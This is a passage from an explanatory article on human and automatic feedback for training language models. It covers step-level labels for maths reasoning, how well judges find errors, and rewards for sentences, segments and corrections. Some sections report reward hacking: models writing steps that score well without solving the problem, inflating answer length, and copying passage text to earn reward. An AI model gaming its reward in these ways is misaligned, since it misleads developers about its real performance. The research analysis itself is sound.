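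The features can also help check the reasons judges give. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset explained some of their choices in writing, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. It found a match for 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features, so the explanations often describe a real difference between the responses. But this doesn't show that the difference decided the choice, because a judge who chose on a whim and then described an obvious difference would also have produced a match.

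### Confident wording and unreported errors

Tone can affect which errors judges report. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested this by giving models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

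| Hidden instruction about confidence | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones, although the researchers found that half as many cautious responses as authoritative ones contained errors. The workers missed most of the errors in the authoritative responses, even though they had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia.

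The researchers checked about 300 responses across five instructions, so each percentage comes from roughly 60 responses or fewer. They had also designed the experiment and could probably recognise the tones, which might have influenced their marks. The instructions also changed more than the wording. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

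Still, the size of the gap suggests that a confident tone can keep judges from noticing errors. A judge could honestly say she preferred a response because it was accurate, when its tone had persuaded her that it was. Her stated reason would be partly correct, but it would leave out the tone and the errors she had missed.

### From a feature to a place in the text

A feature that predicts judges' choices may not be the reason for them. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism seems unlikely to explain this. When Movva and colleagues read examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Annotators probably objected to the irrelevance, and might have welcomed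 the same sentences in answer to a different prompt.

Even when a feature influences choices, it describes the whole response. If the hedge in pasta Answer A moved from the first sentence to the last, the answer might get the same rating for admitting limits, but a judge who stopped reading early would no longer see the hedge.

Some errors may not show up as features. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Changing "sooner" to "longer" in Answer B would reverse its conclusion but might barely change its embedding.

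The estimated weights also describe averages over many judges. Suppose having fewer severe errors has a weight of 0.53, which corresponds to the 63 percent that Li and colleagues found, and admitting limits has an invented weight of −0.20. If the pasta answers differed only in these two properties, Answer A would total 0.33, and the formula would predict that 58 percent of judges choose it. The other 42 percent may choose B for different reasons, but the formula uses the same weights for every judge.

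## Step-by-step labels: finding the first error in a chain of reasoning

When a judge says that the fourth line of a calculation is wrong, other people can check, which they can't do when she says that a response is too cautious. Mathematics therefore gives the clearest evidence of how well people locate errors, and of whether training a reward model on those locations improves it.

Researchers learn where human judges locate errors through process supervision, in which the judges label individual steps of the reasoning. Outcome supervision evaluates only the final answer and usually needs no human judge, because a program can check that answer.

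### Labelling up to the first wrong step

The best-known set of step labels is PRM800K, which researchers at OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems, and a version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

One solution in the paper is about a class of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The model correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. In the seventh step it incorrectly simplifies this to 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which is 20 points too low. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, but the average comes out as 83.33 instead of 84.

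A judge labels the steps of a solution in order. In PRM800K, a positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. For about 95 percent of the data, the task ended at the first negative step. Judges knew the correct final answer but didn't see a worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want them to favour one method.

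Stopping at the first error keeps the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Without an answer key, a judge has to find a mistake before she can call a solution wrong, so marking the step where she found it takes about as much work as marking the whole solution wrong.

Labeling only the first error also avoids having to decide whether the later steps are correct. The model later correctly calculates that 80 × 21 is 1,680, but that number doesn't belong in this problem. For *PROCESSBENCH*, a test of how well models find errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts for only the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is often debatable.

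First-error labels leave out everything after the first mistake, including later, unrelated mistakes and steps that repair the first one. They also make errors look more concentrated in early steps than they are. Suppose every step has a 10 percent chance of introducing a new error. The first error will be in step 1 in 10 percent of solutions but in step 10 in only about 4 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors came in the first few steps, and some of that pattern must come from this effect.

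The errors in PRM800K aren't a typical sample. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed judges solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Only about 14 percent of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. This selection made the labels more useful for training but less useful for estimating where the model usually goes wrong.

### Turning step scores into a solution score

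A process reward model, or PRM, learns from step labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. An outcome reward model, or ORM, learns from labels on final answers. Developers often use both to pick the best of many solutions to one problem, which requires a single score for each solution.

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90. Two common ways to combine them are the product and the minimum:

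$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.90 \approx 0.17 \qquad\qquad \min(0.98,\ 0.95,\ 0.20,\ 0.90) = 0.20$$

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product estimates the probability that every step is correct. The minimum is the score of the weakest step. Both are low here because of the third step, but neither shows which step is responsible.

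The two rules can rank solutions differently. If one solution has 20 steps at 0.97 each and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60, the product ranks the short solution higher, by 0.58 to 0.54, while the minimum ranks the long one higher, by 0.97 to 0.60. Lightman and colleagues note that the product slightly penalises longer solutions. The choice of rule hardly mattered in their main test, where the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500.

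### What step labels add to final answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using primary-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check 200 right answers from each system for faulty steps. In a problem about face masks, one model wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

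Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose among them by taking the most common final answer or using a reward model.

| How the model learned to write solutions | How the system chose one | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
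| Rewards for right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating human solutions counts as process supervision here, because the model learns from every step. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than rewarding right answers did, but far fewer faulty steps.

The last two rows compare step labels with final-answer labels more directly, and their results are nearly the same on both measures. The figures for faulty steps are also noisy. The PRM's figure was 0.5 percent if both raters had to find an error and 6.5 percent if one was enough. The PRM also wasn't trained on step labels alone. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started its training from the finished ORM, which was trained on final answers.

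Although the ORM was trained on final-answer labels, its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85 percent of the time) than the final-answer labels (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer and compare. This result is stronger evidence than the altered Reddit summaries that labels on whole responses can teach a model where errors are. But in simple arithmetic a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold elsewhere.

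About six months later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The ORM chose only slightly better than a majority vote, while the PRM did much better than both. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. They repeated the test on 234 questions from recent exams that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. The PRM chose a correct solution for 72.9 percent of these questions, the ORM for 63.8 percent and the majority vote for 61.3 percent.

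However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random solutions, while the PRM's consisted of solutions chosen to be difficult, which judges had labelled. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, training smaller reward models on the same set of solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM in place of human judges. One group of models learned from the large PRM's step labels up to the first error, another from its score for the whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer.

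Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Verdicts on whole solutions came next, probably because they rejected solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The same judge supplied both the step labels and the verdicts, so this is good evidence that judging each step is itself an advantage. But that judge was a model that applied the same standard every time. People disagree about steps, and the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain with their labels.

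Lightman and colleagues point to the amount of data to explain why step labels helped so much more in their study than in the earlier one by Uesato and colleagues. They had labels on almost 50 times as many solutions, and their results suggest that a small set of step labels works about as well as a large set of final-answer labels.

They also argue that final-answer labels carry little information on hard problems. If 95 percent of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong provides only about 0.07 bits of information. If that solution has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its location adds another 3.3 bits. This can't fully explain the PRM's advantage, since it also beat the ORM on the easiest fifth of the problems.

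In both experiments, Lightman and colleagues tested how well reward models choose between finished solutions. They didn't train the model that writes the solutions, so their results don't show that step labels would make it reason differently.

### How well people find the first error

Uesato and colleagues report that two annotators with access to a reference solution agreed on the location of the first major mistake 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators had passed a test, and the researchers later dropped the data of four who often disagreed with others. They measured agreement on the same problems they had used to decide whose data to drop, so the reported agreement is slightly too high.

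Agreement was much worse when the final answer was right and annotators had to judge whether all the steps were correct too. They gave the same verdict 87 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, because most of these solutions had no fault and two people would often agree by chance. If both annotators found fault equally often, these figures imply that each did so in about 11 percent of solutions, and that only about a quarter of the solutions faulted by either annotator were faulted by both. Judges who see a wrong final answer know there is an error to find, and without that clue they often disagree about whether there is one. In one of five examples in the paper, an annotator had rejected a solution because of a blank line before the answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

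Finding the first error in harder mathematics is difficult even for experts. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest error in solutions by 12 open models. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution. If they didn't all agree, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed.

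The table covers the 3,400 solutions they kept. Its first two columns of figures show how often the first three experts all agreed.

| Source of problems | Agreed, solutions with an error | Agreed, solutions without one | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
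| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The first three experts agreed on a little under half of all the solutions they judged, including the discarded ones. Agreement is naturally lower for solutions with errors, because the experts have to pick the same step out of many, while there is only one way to mark a solution as correct.

As the last column shows, around half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer contained a step the experts considered wrong. Outcome supervision that checks only final answers would have rewarded all of them. The models date from 2024, so the rates for current models may be very different.

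*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports almost perfect agreement on where the first error was, among people with no expertise. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions to five kinds of puzzle. People labelled four of these: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, simple logical deduction, and arithmetic. At least three annotators judged each solution, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. A program did most of the labelling for the fifth, matching brackets.

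The difference probably arises because Tyen and colleagues picked puzzles where mistakes would be unambiguous and easy to recognise, such as a word missing from a list. A judge of an olympiad solution may have to decide whether an unproved claim is obvious enough to leave unproved, and two good mathematicians can differ on that. Length doesn't explain the difference, since word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps, more than the solutions in any part of ProcessBench, yet had an alpha of 0.979.

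The definition of an error probably affects agreement too. Even on the primary-school problems, ProcessBench's experts all agreed on only two-thirds of the faulty solutions, while Uesato and colleagues' annotators nearly always agreed. Uesato and colleagues asked only for major mistakes, whereas ProcessBench also counted missing conditions and justifications and encouraged its experts to use their own judgment.

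In the studies of summaries, people agreed much more when they judged preset units. ProcessBench shows that preset units aren't enough to ensure agreement. Its experts all saw the same steps, but they still had to solve a hard problem to judge them.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right either. In BIG-Bench Mistake, an automatic check rejected the final answer in 255 of the 300 arithmetic solutions, but annotators marked a mistake in only 238. So in at least 17 solutions, the check rejected the answer and the majority of annotators found no error. Either those annotators missed a mistake, or the check rejected a right answer because of its format.

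### Steps after a mistake

One word-sorting solution in BIG-Bench Mistake leaves "hypochlorite" out of its fourth step, then includes it in the right place in the final answer. A first-error label marks the fourth step but doesn't record the recovery. This limitation matters more for recent reasoning models, which write long solutions and often go back to fix their own mistakes.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for labelling the steps after the first error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. Suppose the solution about the class average had continued, "Wait, two students scored 100, so the total is 2,520 and the average is 84." The steps that used the bad total would be labelled wrong, and this correction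 would be labelled right.

The rules settle by convention a question that Zheng and colleagues considered debatable. They count the statement that 80 × 21 is 1,680 as wrong because of its position in the chain of reasoning, even though the arithmetic is correct.

OpenAI's o1 model, rather than people, labelled the training data. People with university degrees then reviewed labels on a test set and accepted 96.3 percent of o1's, compared with 72.6 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8 percent of GPT-4o's. The reviewers saw each label with the model's explanation, so, as with the reviewed marks in *JuICE*, people working from scratch might have matched o1 less often.

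Yang, He and colleagues also tested whether existing PRMs could recognise a good solution that contains a corrected mistake. All the test solutions ended with the right answer. One PRM accepted 98 percent of those without errors and 88 percent of those with a corrected error. Another, Math-Shepherd, accepted 79 and 27 percent respectively.

A PRM can fail this test without misjudging any step. If it gives a wrong step 0.20 and the correction 0.95, the product for the whole solution is still below 0.20. Using the product or the minimum of the step scores gives a solution a low score for any mistake, even one that the next line fixes. When Yang, He and colleagues chose between solutions, they used only the score of the last step, so a solution that corrected its mistake could still score well.

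The researchers' own PRM improved only a little when they labelled the steps after the first error. They trained one version on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. Choosing from 64 solutions to each problem, the version with all the labels picked a correct one for 79.2 percent of 500 competition problems, and the cut-off version did so for 78.0 percent. On a harder exam with 30 problems, the scores were seven and six. When the researchers gave the cut-off version extra solutions to equalise the number of labels, it caught up on the 500 problems but got only five right on the exam. Labelling later steps seems to be an efficient way to get more out of each solution, but there's little evidence here that a PRM learns anything from those labels that it can't learn from first-error labels.

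### Do judges dislike visible corrections?

Step labels let a judge mark a mistake and its correction separately. A judge who gives only an overall preference between two solutions may count "Wait, that's wrong" against the one that contains it, even though that sentence is part of the correction.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) tested this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, using pairs of correct answers to questions from MATH and from LiveBench, a general benchmark. In each pair, only one answer backtracked, meaning that it went back over its own reasoning. The researchers told a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to act as an annotator and gave it either standard instructions for human annotators or a minimal request to pick the better answer. The table shows how often it preferred the answer without backtracking.

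| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Minimal | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Minimal | 70% | 78% |

The top two rows partly measure a dislike of length. The bottom two rows reduce that problem, and the preference remains, but the samples were small. The researchers started with 50 questions from each source, and some didn't yield a usable pair. The LiveBench percentages are consistent with 27 pairs, in which case 56 percent would mean 15 against 12.

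The experiment shows how one model imitates an annotator, since no people took part. Human judges might be less patient than the model with repeated expressions of doubt in a solution, or they might find them reassuring. The instructions also affected the results, which suggests developers could reduce the bias by telling judges not to penalise corrections.

A judge who prefers the direct answer may be right to. Zhao and colleagues looked at ten questions answered by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and found that most of its backtracking fixed nothing. But training on many such preferences can favour the less accurate style. Suppose a model can't tell in advance which questions are hard, so it must use one style for all of them. On nine questions out of ten, both styles give the right answer, and judges prefer the direct one because it's shorter. On the tenth, only the careful style gets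 it right. The direct style wins 90 percent of the comparisons, so training on them would favour it, even though the careful style is right every time.

The preference labels fail here because they record which answer was better but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that any training method that uses only comparisons will, for some goal, produce a model that falls well short of the best it could have been, even with unlimited and error-free labels. The possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from.

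The proof does not apply if judges' choices are noisy in exactly the way the standard Bradley-Terry formula assumes, because the noise then reveals how strong a preference is. A 51 percent majority means a small difference and a 99 percent majority a large one. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real choices are so informative, particularly about reasoning. They also show that adding a few actual scores to the comparisons would remove most of the problem.

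### Step rewards and checked answers

Human step labels are expensive, so most newer PRMs learn from automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. If seven of eight attempts succeed from the sixth step of the class-average solution and none succeed from the seventh, the seventh step is probably wrong.

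This measures how promising a step is for a particular model, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail even after a good step, and a strong one may notice a mistake and recover from it. Yang, He and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, and the labels matched for only 79 percent of the comparisons, and less often for longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing, since labelling about a million steps took some 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

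The evidence on whether human labels are better than automatic ones is mixed. In ProcessBench, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100 at finding the first error, while the best of the other PRMs scored 42.1. But Yang, He and colleagues trained the same base model on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, then tested both versions on long solutions with self-corrections. Both judged steps equally well, but the one trained on automatic labels was better at choosing solutions. The labels in PRM800K stop at the first error and come from an older model's shorter solutions, which may be why they helped less on these long ones.

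Developers can instead reward the model whenever its final answer passes a check, without scoring the steps. According to Zhao and colleagues, this kind of training had produced the greatest advances in reasoning by May 2025. PRMs had proved useful for choosing among finished solutions, but were harder to use for training the model that writes them. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, a 2025 paper on problems with images, calls such training "largely uncharted" and says that earlier attempts to use step scores directly as rewards tended to fail. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to write steps that score highly without solving the problem, whereas a checked answer is harder to fake.

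The most successful training signal for mathematics checks only the final answer and doesn't locate the error. This works because a program can check millions of answers, and over that many attempts a model can learn which kinds of steps tend to fail. But the ProcessBench figures show that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and the method needs answers that a program can check. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. A travel plan or a research report has no such measure and no agreed steps, so feedback on parts of ordinary prose has to use other units, such as sentences.

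## Training on finer feedback: rewards for sentences, segments and corrections

Researchers have trained models on rewards for single sentences, rewards for shorter passages and corrections that people write into a response. All three have mostly improved whatever the feedback covered. How much of the improvement comes from locating the fault is less clear, because judges who give finer feedback usually also answer a clearer question or provide better text for the model to learn from. Rewards on small units can also change how much a model writes, sometimes by accident.

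### Three kinds of error and three units

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early experiment of this kind. T5-large, a small model even then, answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Crowd workers then marked three types of error in its answers:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
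- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information

The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error started and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause contained something irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a false statement. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned irrelevance errors to clauses, which they separated at commas and semicolons, and false statements to sentences. They assigned missing information to the whole answer.

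The factual marks are incomplete because workers didn't check the facts in any passage they had already marked as irrelevant. A statement that was both false and irrelevant therefore counts only as irrelevant.

The same workers also compared answers in the ordinary way. In about six minutes, a worker could either mark the errors in one answer to a question or compare four answers to it in all six possible pairs.

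Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first gives each clause +1 or −1, the second does the same for each sentence, and the third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on the workers' overall preferences.

The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 71 percent of the time, while the preference model picked the preferred answer 57 percent of the time. Both models judged whole answers, so the gap can't be due to one judging smaller pieces of text. Apparently, judging one specific kind of fault was easier to learn than judging overall quality.

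### Where each reward enters the answer

During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and each token receives a reward, which is zero for most tokens apart from a small penalty:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}$$

R<sub>k</sub> is the reward model for error type k, and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 at the last token of unit j and 0 elsewhere, so the reward for a sentence comes at its end. The last term penalises the trained model for drifting from the starting model.

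The paper illustrates this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

| Sentence in the answer | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water takes longer to boil there (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| It boils at a lower temperature there (true) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

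In the same illustration, the preference model gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35 at the end.

The training algorithm, PPO, credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later, and compares them with a prediction of the reward still to come. If the only reward is on the last token, every word in the answer can be blamed for a low score. If each sentence has its own reward, a penalty for the first sentence can't count against the words in the second, but a penalty for the second may still count against the words in the first.

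The total for this answer is +0.9, although its direct answer to the question is wrong. A model can therefore make up for a false sentence by adding true ones. Training still wouldn't encourage the false sentence, since replacing it with a correct one would raise the total to 1.9.

### Does the location of the reward matter by itself?

Wu and colleagues' clearest test of whether the location of feedback matters was their second task, in which GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One version of GPT-2 received a single reward at the end of the text for low toxicity. The other received a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence raised or lowered the toxicity score.

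If the text scores 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.6 after three, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.6. The single reward would be 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. The two totals always differ by 1, so the two versions had essentially the same goal and differed only in where the reward arrived.

For each prompt, the researchers took the worst toxicity score among four continuations. The average of these scores fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also reduced toxicity faster and kept the text more fluent. This is good evidence that locating the toxicity helps, though the continuations had at most 48 tokens and the detector that supplied the rewards also measured the result.

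*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) makes a similar comparison for training with several rewards at once. Two methods calculate the same credit from each reward, but one gives every token the sum, while the other directs each reward's credit to the tokens it concerns. The second method had the better average on all three tasks and all six models, and its advantage grew with the number of rewards. However, some of these rewards concerned an obvious part of the response, which is rarely true of people's objections to prose. One reward, for the format of tool calls, depended only on the tags around the call, and a program checked it.

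The question-answering experiment is harder to interpret because the two systems learned from different labels. People who reviewed answers to 200 test questions found that the model trained with three rewards made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answer was more complete for 19.5 percent of questions and less complete for 9.5 percent, with ties for the rest. The preference-trained model also wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than it had before reinforcement learning. The model trained with three rewards did not, but it improved little on the starting model in this respect.

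People judging overall quality preferred the answer from the model with three rewards for 30.5 percent of questions, the other answer for 24.5 percent, and neither for 45 percent. The difference is small, 61 questions against 49, and chance could easily produce it. Finer feedback clearly reduced the marked types of error, but it is less certain that people liked the answers better.

### How three rewards set the length of an answer

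Wu and colleagues made the answers longer or shorter by changing only the weight on relevance. The relevance and accuracy columns below show the share of clauses or sentences in which the reward models found no error. A higher completeness score is better.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Length (shortest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 100 |
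| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 146 |

The weights may explain why. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses from a passage. It earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight twice, once for each clause. The net reward is 0.1 if that weight is 0.2, so the model gains by copying, but −0.3 if the weight is 0.4. This calculation leaves out completeness, which would usually raise the reward for copying.

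The effect became extreme when the researchers removed the relevance reward. Answers became about three-quarters longer as the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Completeness rose sharply, but accuracy fell a little. When they removed the accuracy reward instead, the answers became short, direct and often false, because the model stopped referring to the passages.

Adding rewards across sentences can also favour safe statements. With the standard weights, a relevant one-clause sentence that the accuracy model accepts earns 0.8. A more specific claim with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.5, so a vague sentence that is certainly true earns more, provided the relevance model accepts it. The specific claim still earns more than saying nothing as long as its chance of being right is above 20 percent. Because the same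 weights can reward both safe filler and guesses that are probably wrong, a developer can't tell from the unit of feedback alone whether a model will become more cautious.

Rewarding whole responses can also encourage longer ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way that models raise their reward without doing the task better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training with one reward per response increased Qwen3-8B's average answer on a benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. When smaller units are rewarded, length can also affect the reward through the number of units.

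### Letting people correct the faulty words

A correction shows what should replace a faulty passage, which a mark alone does not. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected corrections for a model that described images and answered questions about them, but often mentioned things that weren't there. Annotators rewrote the false segments in about 1,400 responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41 percent of the corrections, positions for 20 percent and numbers for 17 percent.

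Each corrected response is paired with the original and treated as the preferred version. The training signal starts at the first change, so if a judge changed "sooner" to "longer" in Answer B about pasta, it would start at that word. The signal also starts at the first change in CH-Wang and colleagues' pairs of rewritten answers, and training on those pairs beat training on plain choices by 169 Elo points.

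Corrections should also limit the damage when a judge overlooks an error, because the error stays in both the original and the corrected version. If the error comes before the first correction, training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Yu and colleagues went further and gave corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones. If 5 of a response's 64 words were corrected, their share of the total weight would rise from 8 to 30 percent. People checked the trained models' responses to 146 prompts for hallucinations, meaning statements that didn't match the image.

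| Training | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Base model | 74.7% |
| Extra training on human-labelled questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% |
| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5% |

The extra weight changed the result by three responses out of 146. It reduced errors about positions, but plain DPO made fewer errors about numbers. Most of the benefit of the human feedback therefore came from the corrected pairs, which already show where the fault is, and about half of the total improvement came before the model was trained on any corrections.

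Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as a roughly ten times larger set of ordinary preference labels. That set came from another project, with different responses and annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's form. The model trained on corrections also scored lower than before on detailed descriptions (from 79.7 to 75.3) and complex reasoning (from 97.7 to 91.6), but higher on conversation (from 89.3 to 93.1).

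Image descriptions are unusually easy to correct because an annotator can check them against the picture and see, for example, that there is no second dog. Someone correcting a tactless paragraph has no such reference, so two people might rewrite it in opposite directions.

### Rewards that software infers from whole-response labels

Marks and corrections cost money, so many researchers try to get local rewards from ordinary preference labels. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used about 700,000 such labels. They split each response wherever the next token is hard to predict, because they expect words within a phrase to be easier to predict than the start of a new one. They then train a reward model to score each segment so that the average score predicts, through the Bradley-Terry formula, which response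 people chose.

These segment rewards don't show where human judges located the fault, because no judge pointed to a segment. As with token rewards, different sets of scores can predict the same choices. The reward model would even score a closing paragraph that no judge had read, based on judges' choices about other responses with similar wording.

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with rewards on units of text of different sizes. A GPT-4 model then compared Phi3-mini's answers with reference answers to 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate from these comparisons adjusts for the GPT-4 model's bias toward long answers.

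| Unit of reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 14.4% | 18.9% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Token | 26.5% | 27.8% | 1,940 |

Sentence rewards beat whole-response rewards only when the comparison did not adjust for length. They made answers 21 percent longer, which seems to explain most of their apparent advantage. The "sentences" were often only clauses, because the software also split the text at commas and colons. Segment rewards did best with and without the length adjustment, and they beat whole-response and token rewards on two other models.

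The reward model learns from the average of its segment scores, but reinforcement learning then maximises their sum. If every segment scores 0.5, an answer with eight segments has the same average as one with four but twice the sum. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the typical score for a segment at that point in a response, so an ordinary segment adds about zero to the sum. Removing the adjustment lengthened answers from 2,257 to 2,446 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 31.1 to 19.6 percent.

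The way the software spread a segment's reward over its tokens also affected the length of answers. Dividing the reward evenly gave answers of 2,257 characters. Giving the full reward to every token in the segment shortened them to 1,795, and giving it to only one token lengthened them to 2,666. Long answers often contained a few segments with very negative scores, which counted many times over when every token received the full reward and carried less weight when only one did. The judgments of the segments were the same each time, so a developer could easily mistake an effect of how the reward was spread for something that judges want.

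An ordinary reward model can't be used as is to score segments, because a score that works for finished responses may mean little for part of one. When Yin and colleagues tried this, the answers shrank to 691 characters, less than half their length before training, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4 percent, below the untrained model's.

Newer methods find local credit in other ways:

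- *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The software learns the division among tokens while it trains the language model.
- RED, as *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes it, scores longer and longer beginnings of a response and uses the changes in score as credit.
- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment* itself proposes to estimate how much a training update at each position would help the reward, and to let the model learn more from the positions where it would help most.

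These methods all distribute a reward model's existing judgment of a response across its parts. They may make training more efficient, but if the reward model has learned to favor a confident tone, they will assign the credit to confident words. We can't tell from an improved benchmark score whether the credited words are the ones that influenced the judges.

### Faults that no sentence contains

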